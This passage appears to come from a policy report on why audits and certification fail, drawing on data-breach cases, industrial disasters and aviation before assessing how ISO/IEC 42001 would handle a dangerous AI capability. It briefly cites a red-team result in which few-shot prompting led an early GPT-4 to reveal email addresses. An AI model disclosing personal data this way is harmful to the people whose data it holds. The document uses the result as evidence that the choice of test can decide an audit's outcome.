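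DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of browser makers withdrawing their trust. The Dutch government had to rush to replace the certificates on its own websites, and asked Microsoft to delay the Dutch release of the update that would block the old ones. Enforcement partly worked, since a bad finding did stop the company. But the finding came from a user and a browser, after the damage was done, and acting on it was disruptive because so many services relied on DigiNotar.

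Google engineers later developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that authorities issue. Website owners can monitor the logs for certificates they did not request. This lets people who would be harmed by a false certificate look for one themselves, without waiting for the next audit, though it does not make an authority harder to break into.

### What the Delve files contain

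Investigators could examine real breaches at Target and DigiNotar. The case of Delve, an American company that sells compliance software, rests mainly on leaked documents and disputed accounts of how Delve used them. Two former MIT students founded the company in 2023, and investors soon valued it at $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Delve's customers use its software to prepare for SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates.

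In March 2026, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous former customer of the company Delve, alleged that the company produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for them. The post draws on draft reports linked from a spreadsheet that had been open to the public. DeepDelver counted 575 files: 81 ISO/IEC 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492.

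Shared wording does not prove fraud. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* argues that companies following the same standards with the same set of controls will naturally have similar reports. This reasonably explains identical descriptions of a control, since a hundred companies whose laptops lock automatically could all use the same sentence to say so.

Identical test results are harder to explain. The files included 259 Type II reports, in which the auditor is supposed to test whether controls worked over a period. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that the auditor could not test the same four controls because the relevant event had never happened. By these accounts, no company had suffered a security incident, made a significant change to its key staff or lost a customer. The same word was missing from every report's conclusion about security incidents. If each company had a 90%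 chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion.

However, these were drafts. Delve says that it gives customers a draft to edit, that independent licensed auditors then test the controls, and that only the auditors issue final reports. If the auditors replaced the standard text with their own results, the final reports could be sound even though the drafts were careless. DeepDelver alleges that audit firms signed the template with little change, and points to drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its system. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would settle most of this dispute.

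DeepDelver also describes being a Delve customer. Delve first asked for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have been paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says that the test never took place, and that Delve recorded training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither. Delve denies creating fake evidence and says that its ready-made board minutes and policies are templates for customers to correct. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. The company's own statements were therefore false whatever Delve did, and the admission is a reason to treat the account with some caution.

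Delve first told customers, in an email that DeepDelver reproduces, that human error had made the spreadsheet public. Its chief executive, Kaushik, later blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought the service under false pretences, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Both explanations could be true, and in both Delve accepts that the spreadsheet was its own. Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and said that Delve had fallen short of its standards. He announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting automation related to audits. These changes suggest that Delve had found something wrong with its audit arrangements, but they are not an admission of fraud. Delve also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests.

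### What anyone has established about Delve

Outside bodies have so far established very little about Delve itself. The startup investor Y Combinator removed the company from its directory, and The Tech reports that one founder described this as "parting ways". The AICPA, the accountants' institute, is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, but its notice does not name Delve or include any findings.

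The institute has been clearer about the general practice. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), SOC 2 engagements break professional standards if the auditor does not respond to each client's particular risks and so produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Accounting firms in the institute's peer-review programme have other accountants check their work. In May 2026 the institute told these reviewers that checking one file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, they may select several files, often about five, and compare them.

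That advice is useful because a buyer who receives one polished report cannot see that hundreds of other companies have the same one, and neither can a reviewer who opens a single file. Some auditors had noticed the pattern before the allegations appeared. In February, the Journal of Accountancy quoted an auditor at the firm Schellman who said of some template reports that any five would be "exactly the same", apart from the client's logo.

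One group of plaintiffs sued Delve after a data breach at Mercor, a company that uses contractors to train AI models. The suit also names Mercor and the software company BerriAI, whose compliance Delve had handled. The complaint cites the whistleblower's claims about Delve, but a complaint contains allegations, so it adds no independent evidence that those claims are true.

TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Delve handled the certifications of Context AI, the AI agent training startup that had the incident. This does not show that a bad audit caused the incident. Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers. If 2% of ordinary software companies disclosed an incident each year, about 34 of Delve's customers would too, even if every audit had been excellent.

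If the allegations are true, the auditors were not independent, because the company that helped customers prepare for the audit also wrote its conclusions. If Delve's account is true, its customers still relied on audit firms that Delve later decided to remove. Buyers had little chance of noticing in either case. Corporate Compliance Insights describes companies that receive a vendor's SOC 2 report, relax and move on. Some of DeepDelver's large customers did much the same, but others asked for the penetration test and the risk assessment behind the report. Those requests exposed the problem, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals.

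### Why vendors' choice of evaluator lowers standards

*How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), by the security researchers Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Ross Anderson, offers a more general explanation. It traces the certification of banking equipment to the Ware report of 1970, which a task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation wrote for the US Defense Department. The task force wanted certifiers to examine a whole computer system as installed, including the people and procedures around it, and to re-examine it after changes. The government would run the system, certify it and suffer if secrets leaked, so it had good reason to examine it strictly.

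Commercial certification separated these roles. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor typically hires a licensed laboratory and helps define what the product should resist. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) had warned that a vendor would probably look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, charges the least and finishes soonest.

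Standards can fall without corruption. Suppose one laboratory spends an extra month looking for flaws. Its client pays more and starts selling a month later than a rival laboratory's client, who holds the same certificate. The thorough laboratory loses work until it becomes quicker or leaves the business. Nobody has to decide to lower the standard, and its text may stay the same.

Saar Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson reported in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008) that they could tap two widely used British payment terminals with simple tools, including a bent paper clip, and record both the card details and the PIN. Both models had passed security evaluations. Cardholders were most at risk, but they had not chosen the laboratory that evaluated the terminals and could not read its report. If a thief used a stolen PIN, a bank might also blame the cardholder for carelessness.

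Letting vendors choose their evaluators does have advantages. The US government used to evaluate secure computer products itself, and the process could take so long that a product was out of date before it was certified. Competing laboratories are faster, and some have a reputation to protect. Speed would matter a lot to an AI developer that releases a major model every few months. A government could keep several competing evaluators and still assign them to clients at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors.

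The three cases fit the theory to different degrees. Target and DigiNotar both used established firms, and there is no good evidence that either shopped around for a lenient one, so their audits may just have been too shallow. Delve's arrangement looks more like the problem that Murdoch and colleagues describe, but with a software company between the auditors and their clients. Delve says that customers could bring their own auditor or pick one from its network. According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of customers in the previous six months used one of two firms. If that is right, a strict auditor that annoyed Delve risked losing hundreds of clients at once, which is a much stronger pressure than the fear of losing one.

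### The breaches that never happened

Post-mortems are good at showing how an audit can fail, but not how often audits fail. Suppose 10,000 companies are certified, and attackers would have breached 200 of them without the required controls. If the controls stop 150 of those attacks, 50 companies are still breached. Investigators will write about some of those 50 and none of the 150, so someone who reads only their reports will see certification fail every time, even though it prevented three-quarters of the breaches.

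Well-known failures are also a biased sample. The Target breach became famous because it was huge, and the DigiNotar breach because it affected so many people outside the company. Thousands of routine audits led somebody to delete an old account or install an update, and nobody investigated whether that prevented a breach. Breaches at uncertified companies don't count as failures of certification either, although some of those companies might have been safer with a certificate.

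Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer. After the theft, investigators knew which of Target's alarms mattered, but the staff who saw them at the time had to pick them out from all the others. Their response should be compared with how often staff at similar companies ignore alarms and come to no harm. Similarly, DigiNotar's weak password would explain less than it seems to if many certificate authorities that avoided intrusions had equally weak ones.

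Investigators could correct some of this by studying attacks that failed. A company that blocks an intruder could record which control stopped the attack and whether it had added that control because of an audit. But companies have little reason to publish how close they came to a breach, and they may not know when an attacker probed their defenses and moved on.

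## Disasters at audited sites

Industrial disasters resemble catastrophic AI risk more closely than data breaches do, because they kill people and a site can run for decades without one. Investigators also spend months or years investigating them, and their reports sometimes record what auditors had looked at beforehand.

### What investigators expected of auditors

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, read 44 major accident reports and picked out what investigators thought audits could have done differently. They identified nine kinds of failure and put them into four groups:

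| What the audits failed to provide | How they fell short |
|---|---|
| An accurate understanding of threats | Auditors misjudged how much a threat mattered |
| Timely action | Known problems got worse without an adequate response |
| Effective management of problems | People were confused about the audit's purpose and scope |
| Enough focus on threats | Auditors neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork instead of operations, or missed a threat while praising the site's performance |

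The researchers call the last of these "failing silently". It may be the most harmful, because managers who receive praise have less reason to keep looking.

Like the breach investigations, the 44 reports can't show how often audits fail. Hutchinson told the podcast host Kell, in *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, that only about 58 of the thousands of accident reports he went through used the word "audit". Audits may have been irrelevant to the other accidents, or the investigators may not have thought to ask about them.

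*Audit masquerade*, another study by the same researchers, examined a large organisation's own audit reports to see what the corrective actions addressed. Hutchinson told Kell that many recommendations were superficial, and that even audits of the most important controls almost never dealt directly with the source of harm. Auditors examined the vehicle management plan when a vehicle might crush a worker, and the permit for working at height when somebody might fall. Some auditors replied that watching people work is a job for inspectors.

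Hutchinson still thinks audits do more good than harm. He thinks auditors are very good at confirming that a plan exists and was signed recently, but that problems arise when a board believes the auditors have tested whether the plan works.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that processed hydrocarbons. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The instruments gave false readings, and the alarms did not alert the workers. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports 15 deaths and 180 injuries. All the dead were in or near office trailers close to the vent stack.

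Several audits had found serious problems at the refinery before the explosion. Internal studies raised concerns about a major accident after more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 (Gyenes, 2021, *Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits*). Outside auditors reported in 2003 and 2004 that the refinery did not investigate incidents properly. One outside audit checked the refinery against ISO 14001, an environmental management-system standard that works much like ISO/IEC 42001. The auditors warned that managers were missing chances to prevent accidents because they did not deal robustly with inspection and audit findings. A few months before the explosion, an internal report warned that people could die within 12 to 18 months.

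These auditors did much of what critics say auditors cannot do, but nobody who read their findings shut the refinery down or fixed it in time.

BP's wider audit programme had a different weakness. At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up and paid for an outside panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries. In a passage quoted in Allford's *The process safety audit*, it found that the audits focused on legal compliance and on whether the required management systems existed. BP did not appear to use the audits to check whether those systems were making the refineries safer.

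Managers thought the refineries were safe partly because fewer people were getting hurt. CBS News reported the panel's conclusion that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its processes were under control. Most injuries come from slips, falls and vehicles, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows. Suppose a refinery halves its falls from 40 a year to 20 while its yearly chance of an explosion triples from 1% to 3%. Its managers would probably still get their bonuses, because the refinery would have a 97% chance of finishing the year with half the injuries and no explosion.

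The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It had carried out only one planned inspection of process safety at the Texas City refinery, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the focus on injury rates had reduced attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents. This is better evidence of displacement than most complaints about paperwork because it concerns where a regulator sent its inspectors. However, nobody can know whether more inspections would have prevented the explosion.

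Allford points out that auditors have trouble observing infrequent but risky activities, such as starting up or shutting down a plant. The Texas City tower overflowed during a start-up. An auditor who visited on an ordinary day could have watched the unit run normally and found nothing wrong. AI developers also have short periods of unusual risk, such as the first days when staff use a new model internally.

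The lessons have spread slowly, even within BP. In 2022 a naphtha release and fire killed two workers at a BP-operated refinery in Toledo, Ohio, that the Baker panel had reviewed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), written for the 20th anniversary of the Texas City disaster, notes that the board's report on the Toledo fire refers back to Texas City.

### A detector that passed because it existed

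Auditors missed the problem at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, whereas at Texas City managers did not act on what auditors found. In November 2014, about 11 tonnes of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic gas, escaped at La Porte and killed four workers.

The plant's gas detectors were sounding during the leak, but the company had set their alarms to go off only above the recommended exposure limit, and nobody passed the warnings on to the workers. Gyenes reports that an outside auditor had checked the detectors in 2007 and found them in conformance simply because they existed. Between that audit and the accident, the plant went through another outside audit and six internal ones.

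Longer audits would not necessarily have helped. The outside audits, part of the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme, were short. The plant's own compliance audits between 2012 and 2014 lasted five times as long, but they also failed to identify and resolve the weaknesses that contributed to the deaths. To learn whether a detector protects anyone, an auditor has to ask what level sets it off, who hears it and what they do next. This would take perhaps an hour, but the audit has to include those questions.

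According to Allford, the UK's Health and Safety Executive found the same gap after the December 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot, where auditors had checked whether a system was in place, but not how good it was or whether anyone used it.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a tailings dam, which holds the wet, sandy waste left over from mining, collapsed without warning at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil. It released nearly 10 million cubic metres of waste. The flood reached the mine's offices and canteen within minutes, and about 270 people died. The mining company Vale owned the dam. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm, had declared it stable in 2018.

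TÜV SÜD's engineers had examined the right hazard, which was that waste of this kind can suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid. They calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against this, meaning the dam was about 9% stronger than it needed to be to stand up. Specialists commonly recommended at least 1.3.

The difference between 1.09 and 1.3 matters more than it may seem to, because nobody can measure the strength of a whole dam exactly. As an illustration, suppose that errors in the strength estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%. A dam with a calculated safety factor of 1.3 would then have about a 1% chance of being too weak to stand, compared with about 20% for a dam at 1.09. A declaration that the dam is stable would look the same in both cases.

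Commercial pressure seems to have influenced the decision to sign. In a May 2018 email obtained by Brazilian investigators, a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote that the dam looked likely to fail the assessment and that, strictly speaking, the firm could not sign the declaration if it did. He expected Vale to pressure them and ask whether they would sign anyway. According to prosecutors, another consultancy had already calculated a low safety factor and refused to accept it, and Vale had replaced that firm. Anderson had predicted that vendors of security products would choose the most accommodating laboratory, and Vale appears to have chosen its dam auditor the same way. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for AI audits to prevent developers from doing this.

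The Brazilian authorities relied on the certificate. If TÜV SÜD had truthfully refused to declare the dam stable, Vale would immediately have faced restrictions on the dam and pressure to move people out of its path. That prospect probably increased the pressure on TÜV SÜD to sign.

In 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, including five from TÜV SÜD. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay about $7 billion in compensation and repairs. In March 2024 a federal appeals court dismissed the criminal case against Vale's former chief executive, and prosecutors appealed. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse. A dispute over blame that lasts years may do little to deter the next engineer who has to decide quickly whether to sign.

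### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to do much of the work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides on their promotions.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. It relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

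In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a US House of Representatives committee traced how the plane's automated flight-control software, MCAS, got through certification. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an unexpected activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about that test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA.

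The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had these results two years before the first crash. They suggest that many people who were supposed to act for the regulator did not feel free to do so, though they do not show that pressure caused anyone to approve MCAS.

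The FAA's response after that crash was also weak. Its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. A regulator can defend accepting a small risk for a few months if the worst outcome is one more accident, but this is much harder to defend if a single failure could kill a large part of a city.

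Delegation had worked for decades on other aircraft, and ending it would have left the FAA without much of the expertise it relied on. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept the system but gave the agency more control over who serves as a representative and prohibited managers from interfering with representatives' work. AI developers face the same conflict of interest when their own employees run the tests used to judge whether a model is dangerous, and those employees usually have no legal duty to a regulator.

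### Safety cases

Several hazardous industries use safety cases instead of relying mainly on checklists. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The company that runs the system must make the argument, and a regulator or independent assessor looks for flaws in it.

Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator demonstrate how it had identified and controlled its major hazards. Operators could no longer defend themselves just by showing that they had followed the government's rules.

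The Texas City tower shows how the method works. The main claim might be that an overfilled tower will not kill anyone. To support it, BP would have had to argue that operators could see the true liquid level, that an alarm would sound in time, that anything that escaped would go somewhere safe, and that nobody would be working nearby if all of this failed. Each claim would have needed its own evidence, such as test records for the alarm. A reader could then have asked what would happen if the level gauge was wrong, and why there were occupied trailers next to the vent.

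The detectors at La Porte would not have gotten workers out of the building before the gas reached them. An auditor with a checklist could still tick a box because the detectors existed. A safety case would also have exposed this problem, because its writer would have had to explain how the detectors would get workers out in time.

Safety cases can also deal with hazards that no standard lists, since the company has to describe its own system and what could go wrong with it. But this works only if the people writing the safety case want to find those hazards. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who served on the Baker panel, has argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather ask them to show how it could be unsafe. She has also pointed out that there is little evidence that safety cases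 reduce accidents.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's design had posed this danger for decades.

BAE Systems completed the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence less than two years before the accident. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government investigation by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

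He found that the work had become a paperwork exercise, largely because nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after more than 30 years in service. BAE Systems handed over its work with over 40% of the hazards still "open" and over 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The ministry's team did not check the work properly, and QinetiQ signed off without reading the key reports.

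The document listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, a fire in that part of it, but the engineers had judged such a fire unlikely because of mistaken assumptions about the pipe and the fuel system. Somebody needed to look closely at the pipe. More imagination would not have helped much, since the engineers had already thought of the danger.

The review recommended keeping safety cases but changing them. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He also wanted them to be shorter and written by the people who operate the aircraft. He found that long documents written by contractors did little for the crews. Construction workers make a similar complaint about safety clutter, though the Nimrod's paperwork dealt with a deadly hazard and still failed to remove it.

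A safety case therefore helps most with the first of the four questions about assurance, because a company has to name its hazards and explain how it controls them. A safety case does not ensure that the assessor is competent or independent, and an assessor who finds a flaw in the argument still needs the power to ground the aircraft. Britain created a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010 partly to provide that power.

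### What aviation and nuclear power have besides audits

Some of the most heavily audited industries are also among the safest. Scheduled US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. *Culture follows structure*, from England's health safety investigators (HSSIB), argues that aviation, nuclear power and rail greatly reduced harm by making safety management a legal requirement, with named senior managers responsible for it and regular checks that safety controls work.

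That judgement is informed, but it isn't based on a comparison between similar industries with and without the rules. Engines, navigation and simulators also improved over the same years. As Downer argues, the aviation industry learned from a long series of crashes, and its regulators allowed designs to change only slowly.

Both industries also have good ways to learn about near misses. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to confidentially report mistakes to NASA, which does not punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. By contrast, Sahin and colleagues heard that some electricity utilities hesitate to report incidents.

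American nuclear plants also have inspectors who work on site every day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally assigns at least two to each plant, and they can enter the control room at any time. They are more likely than a visiting auditor to be there for a start-up. The commission can also shut a reactor down, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been asleep on duty.

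The regulators also have technical expertise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs thousands of people, many of them engineers and scientists, and pays for its own research, so it does not have to take a company's analysis on trust. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which examines plants using teams that include experienced staff from other plants. Its ratings go to chief executives and can affect insurance costs. Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly plants run, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s.

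The US Navy provides the best example in favour of certification itself. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines to non-combat accidents, about one every three years. The last was the *Thresher*, which sank with 129 people on board. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a certification programme meant only to keep water out of submarines and to get them back to the surface if water gets in. Inspectors require physical evidence, such as test results for a particular weld, and do not accept a statement that someone followed the procedure. A submarine needs a valid certificate to dive without restrictions.

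At the rate before SUBSAFE, the Navy would have lost about 20 more submarines by now. It has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and training surely account for part of the improvement, but it is hard to argue that certification did nothing. SUBSAFE does well on all four questions, but it addresses an unusually simple hazard. A weld either holds or leaks, and AI developers have no equivalent.

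Even the strongest of these systems can miss a serious danger. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure water. The plant had resident inspectors, and the commission's performance indicators for it were all good. In 2001 the commission wanted an early shutdown to look for cracks, but it let the owner wait until February 2002.

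Workers found the hole the following month while repairing cracked tubes in the lid. They were looking there because the Oconee plant in South Carolina had reported similar cracks the year before, and the commission had told owners across the country to check their reactors.

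## How ISO/IEC 42001 would handle a dangerous capability

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a hospital with a scheduling tool to a company training a frontier model. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI risks but leaves the organisation to identify them. The US Navy's submarine inspectors, by contrast, look for one hazard, water getting in.

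Suppose a biologist at a frontier developer has been trying out an unfinished model and suspects that it could substantially help a novice develop a biological weapon. The developer wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its staff follow the standard honestly. The response to this suspicion depends on a series of decisions, most of which the developer makes itself.

### Clauses, controls and companion standards

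The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is India's word-for-word adoption of ISO/IEC 42001. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same layout as those in the security standard ISO/IEC 27001.

| Clause | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its circumstances and interested parties, and set the scope |
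| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, and plan how to assess risks, treat them and assess impacts |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and treatments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements, and deal with their causes |

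Annex A adds 38 reference controls under nine headings, from AI policy to relations with customers. Of these, 25 require the organisation to document something, such as its data sources or its deployment plan. None of the 38 mentions weapons or dangerous capabilities. An organisation does not have to use all of them, and it can add its own. It records its choices and the reasons for them in a "statement of applicability".

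Three companion standards provide some of the detail. ISO/IEC 23894, which CEN/CENELEC adopted unchanged in Europe as *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), gives guidance on managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. Both are advice, so a certifier cannot fail a company for ignoring them. ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, applies to the certifying bodies and adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems.

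### Whether the model is in scope

Under clause 4.3, the developer decides which of its activities the management system covers. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, confirms that the scope can be a single department. If the developer certifies only its customer chat service, an unfinished research model and the biologist's suspicion are both outside the scope. If the scope includes model development, the system covers the suspicion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's certificates include model development.

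A narrow scope also changes who has to take responsibility. The standard defines "top management" as the people who run the part of the organisation inside the scope. A developer that certified only its chat division could therefore meet every leadership requirement without involving the chief executive.

Clause 4.2 requires the developer to identify interested parties and their requirements, then lets it decide which of those requirements to address through the management system. The developer could list a government institute that wants biological tests before release as an interested party without agreeing to its request. Clause 4.1 requires every organisation to decide whether climate change is relevant to it, but the standard has no equivalent requirement for weapons.

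The auditor checks that the developer has documented the scope and considered its own circumstances and interested parties when setting it. A narrow scope can conform if the developer describes it accurately, so a customer has to read the scope to learn whether the certificate covers the dangerous model.

### How a catastrophe can score five out of 25

Even if model development is in scope, the suspicion has to reach the people who assess risks. Control A.3.3 in Annex A is a process for reporting concerns, and the guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, protection from reprisals and a route to management. Clause 8.2 requires a risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. A new model would presumably count as a significant change, but a new suspicion about a model the developer has already assessed might wait until the next planned assessment.

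Clause 6.1.2 then requires the developer to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, which the developer chooses. The suspected capability is plainly a risk if one objective is that no model should help anyone build a weapon, but if the objectives are about accuracy, fairness and uptime, someone has to argue for including it. Once the developer identifies the risk, it must assess the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, as well as the "realistic likelihood" where applicable.

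Many companies score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The developer might give the weapon risk a 1 for likelihood, because nothing like it has ever happened, and a 5 for severity, which makes 5 out of 25. A chatbot that often misquotes the refund policy might get a 5 for likelihood and a 2 for severity, which makes 10. If the developer acts only on scores above 8, it will fix the refund answers and accept the weapon risk.

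Suppose the real chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year and the attack would kill a million people, which is an average of 100 deaths a year. The score doesn't reflect this because the severity scale stops at 5, so an accident that kills ten people and one that kills a million both get a 5.

The standard neither requires nor forbids this kind of scoring, but it requires a process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". A confident auditor could argue that a scale that ranks refunds above a pandemic is not valid, while a less confident one would probably only check that the developer had used the same scale for both risks.

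Clause 6.1.1 requires the developer to have criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones but sets no level itself, so two AI developers could set limits a thousand times apart and both conform to ISO/IEC 42001. Other industries do have set levels. For example, Ziosi and colleagues report that in British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

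### Foreseeable misuse

The hazard could also come up in a separate impact assessment. Clause 6.1.4 requires the developer to determine how a system's deployment, intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals, groups and societies. Of the standard's clauses, this one most clearly covers the biologist's suspicion. The developer could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable when its main competitors' frontier safety frameworks list it. The developer must also consider the results in its risk assessment, so a hazard it dropped there may return.

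Clause 8.4 requires these assessments at planned intervals or when the developer proposes significant changes. The guidance in Annex B adds that an organisation should analyse how people could misuse its systems and consult experts where necessary. It mentions national security and physical harm, but most of its examples are more ordinary, such as access to loans, election misinformation and greenhouse gases. A developer could write about those honestly and at length without considering pathogens.

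*How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), by the audit firm Schellman, describes the assessments of StackAware, a small company that obtained the certificate. StackAware uses OpenAI's models but does not build its own. It considered people faking officials' voices, the loss of whole categories of jobs, and an estimate that training GPT-3 had evaporated 700,000 litres of fresh water. These topics are sensible for a company that transcribes speech, but a frontier developer needs a very different list, and the standard leaves the developer to write it.

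The auditor has to check that the developer assessed foreseeable misuse, documented the result and took it into account. If the assessment of a frontier model left out weapons, a competent auditor should record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor would find it harder to object if the assessment included a single sentence saying that the model refuses requests for help with weapons and the risk is therefore low.

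### Who chooses the tests

Testing could show whether that sentence is true, but no clause requires a test for dangerous capabilities. Clause 9.1 lets the developer decide what to measure and how. Control A.6.2.4 requires the developer to define and document ways of checking the system and criteria for using them. The guidance suggests choosing test data that represent the "intended domain of use", which would not include making weapons. It also suggests a plan for evaluating risks to people and societies, and that plan would be a better basis for a biological test.

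The choice of test can decide the result. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue that duties like those in ISO/IEC 42001 assume measurable criteria but offer little guidance on creating them. They work for an AI audit firm, so they have an interest in making this argument, but their example is persuasive. It uses published results on whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses placed in its prompt. When the testers only asked for the addresses, the model revealed none. When the prompt included one example of a model giving away an address, it did so 51% of the time, and with three examples, 84%.

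A company that had documented only the first test could have reported a perfect result, and its records would have been in order. A biological test leaves even more room for choice. The developer could give the model a multiple-choice exam, or recruit novices and compare how far they get on a harmless laboratory task with and without the model. The novice study would be much more informative but could take months, and the standard does not specify which to use.

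The auditor must check that the developer defined its tests and, if the developer has adopted the control, that it followed them. Judging whether the tests could have revealed the danger takes a specialist. AIQI Consortium says that technical experts may support the auditors, which would help if the certifier can find suitable ones.

### What the developer does about the risk

If tests confirm a suspected dangerous capability, clause 6.1.3 requires the developer to choose how to treat the risk, compare the necessary controls with Annex A and add any that are missing. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

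Schellman lists the four traditional options of accepting, avoiding, transferring and mitigating a risk. StackAware accepted the risk that OpenAI might leak its data to other customers, because it was too small to negotiate for separate systems. It transferred some of the risk of copyright lawsuits to OpenAI by contract. These were reasonable business decisions, but a contract that moves the financial cost of a pandemic from one company to another would not protect anyone from the disease.

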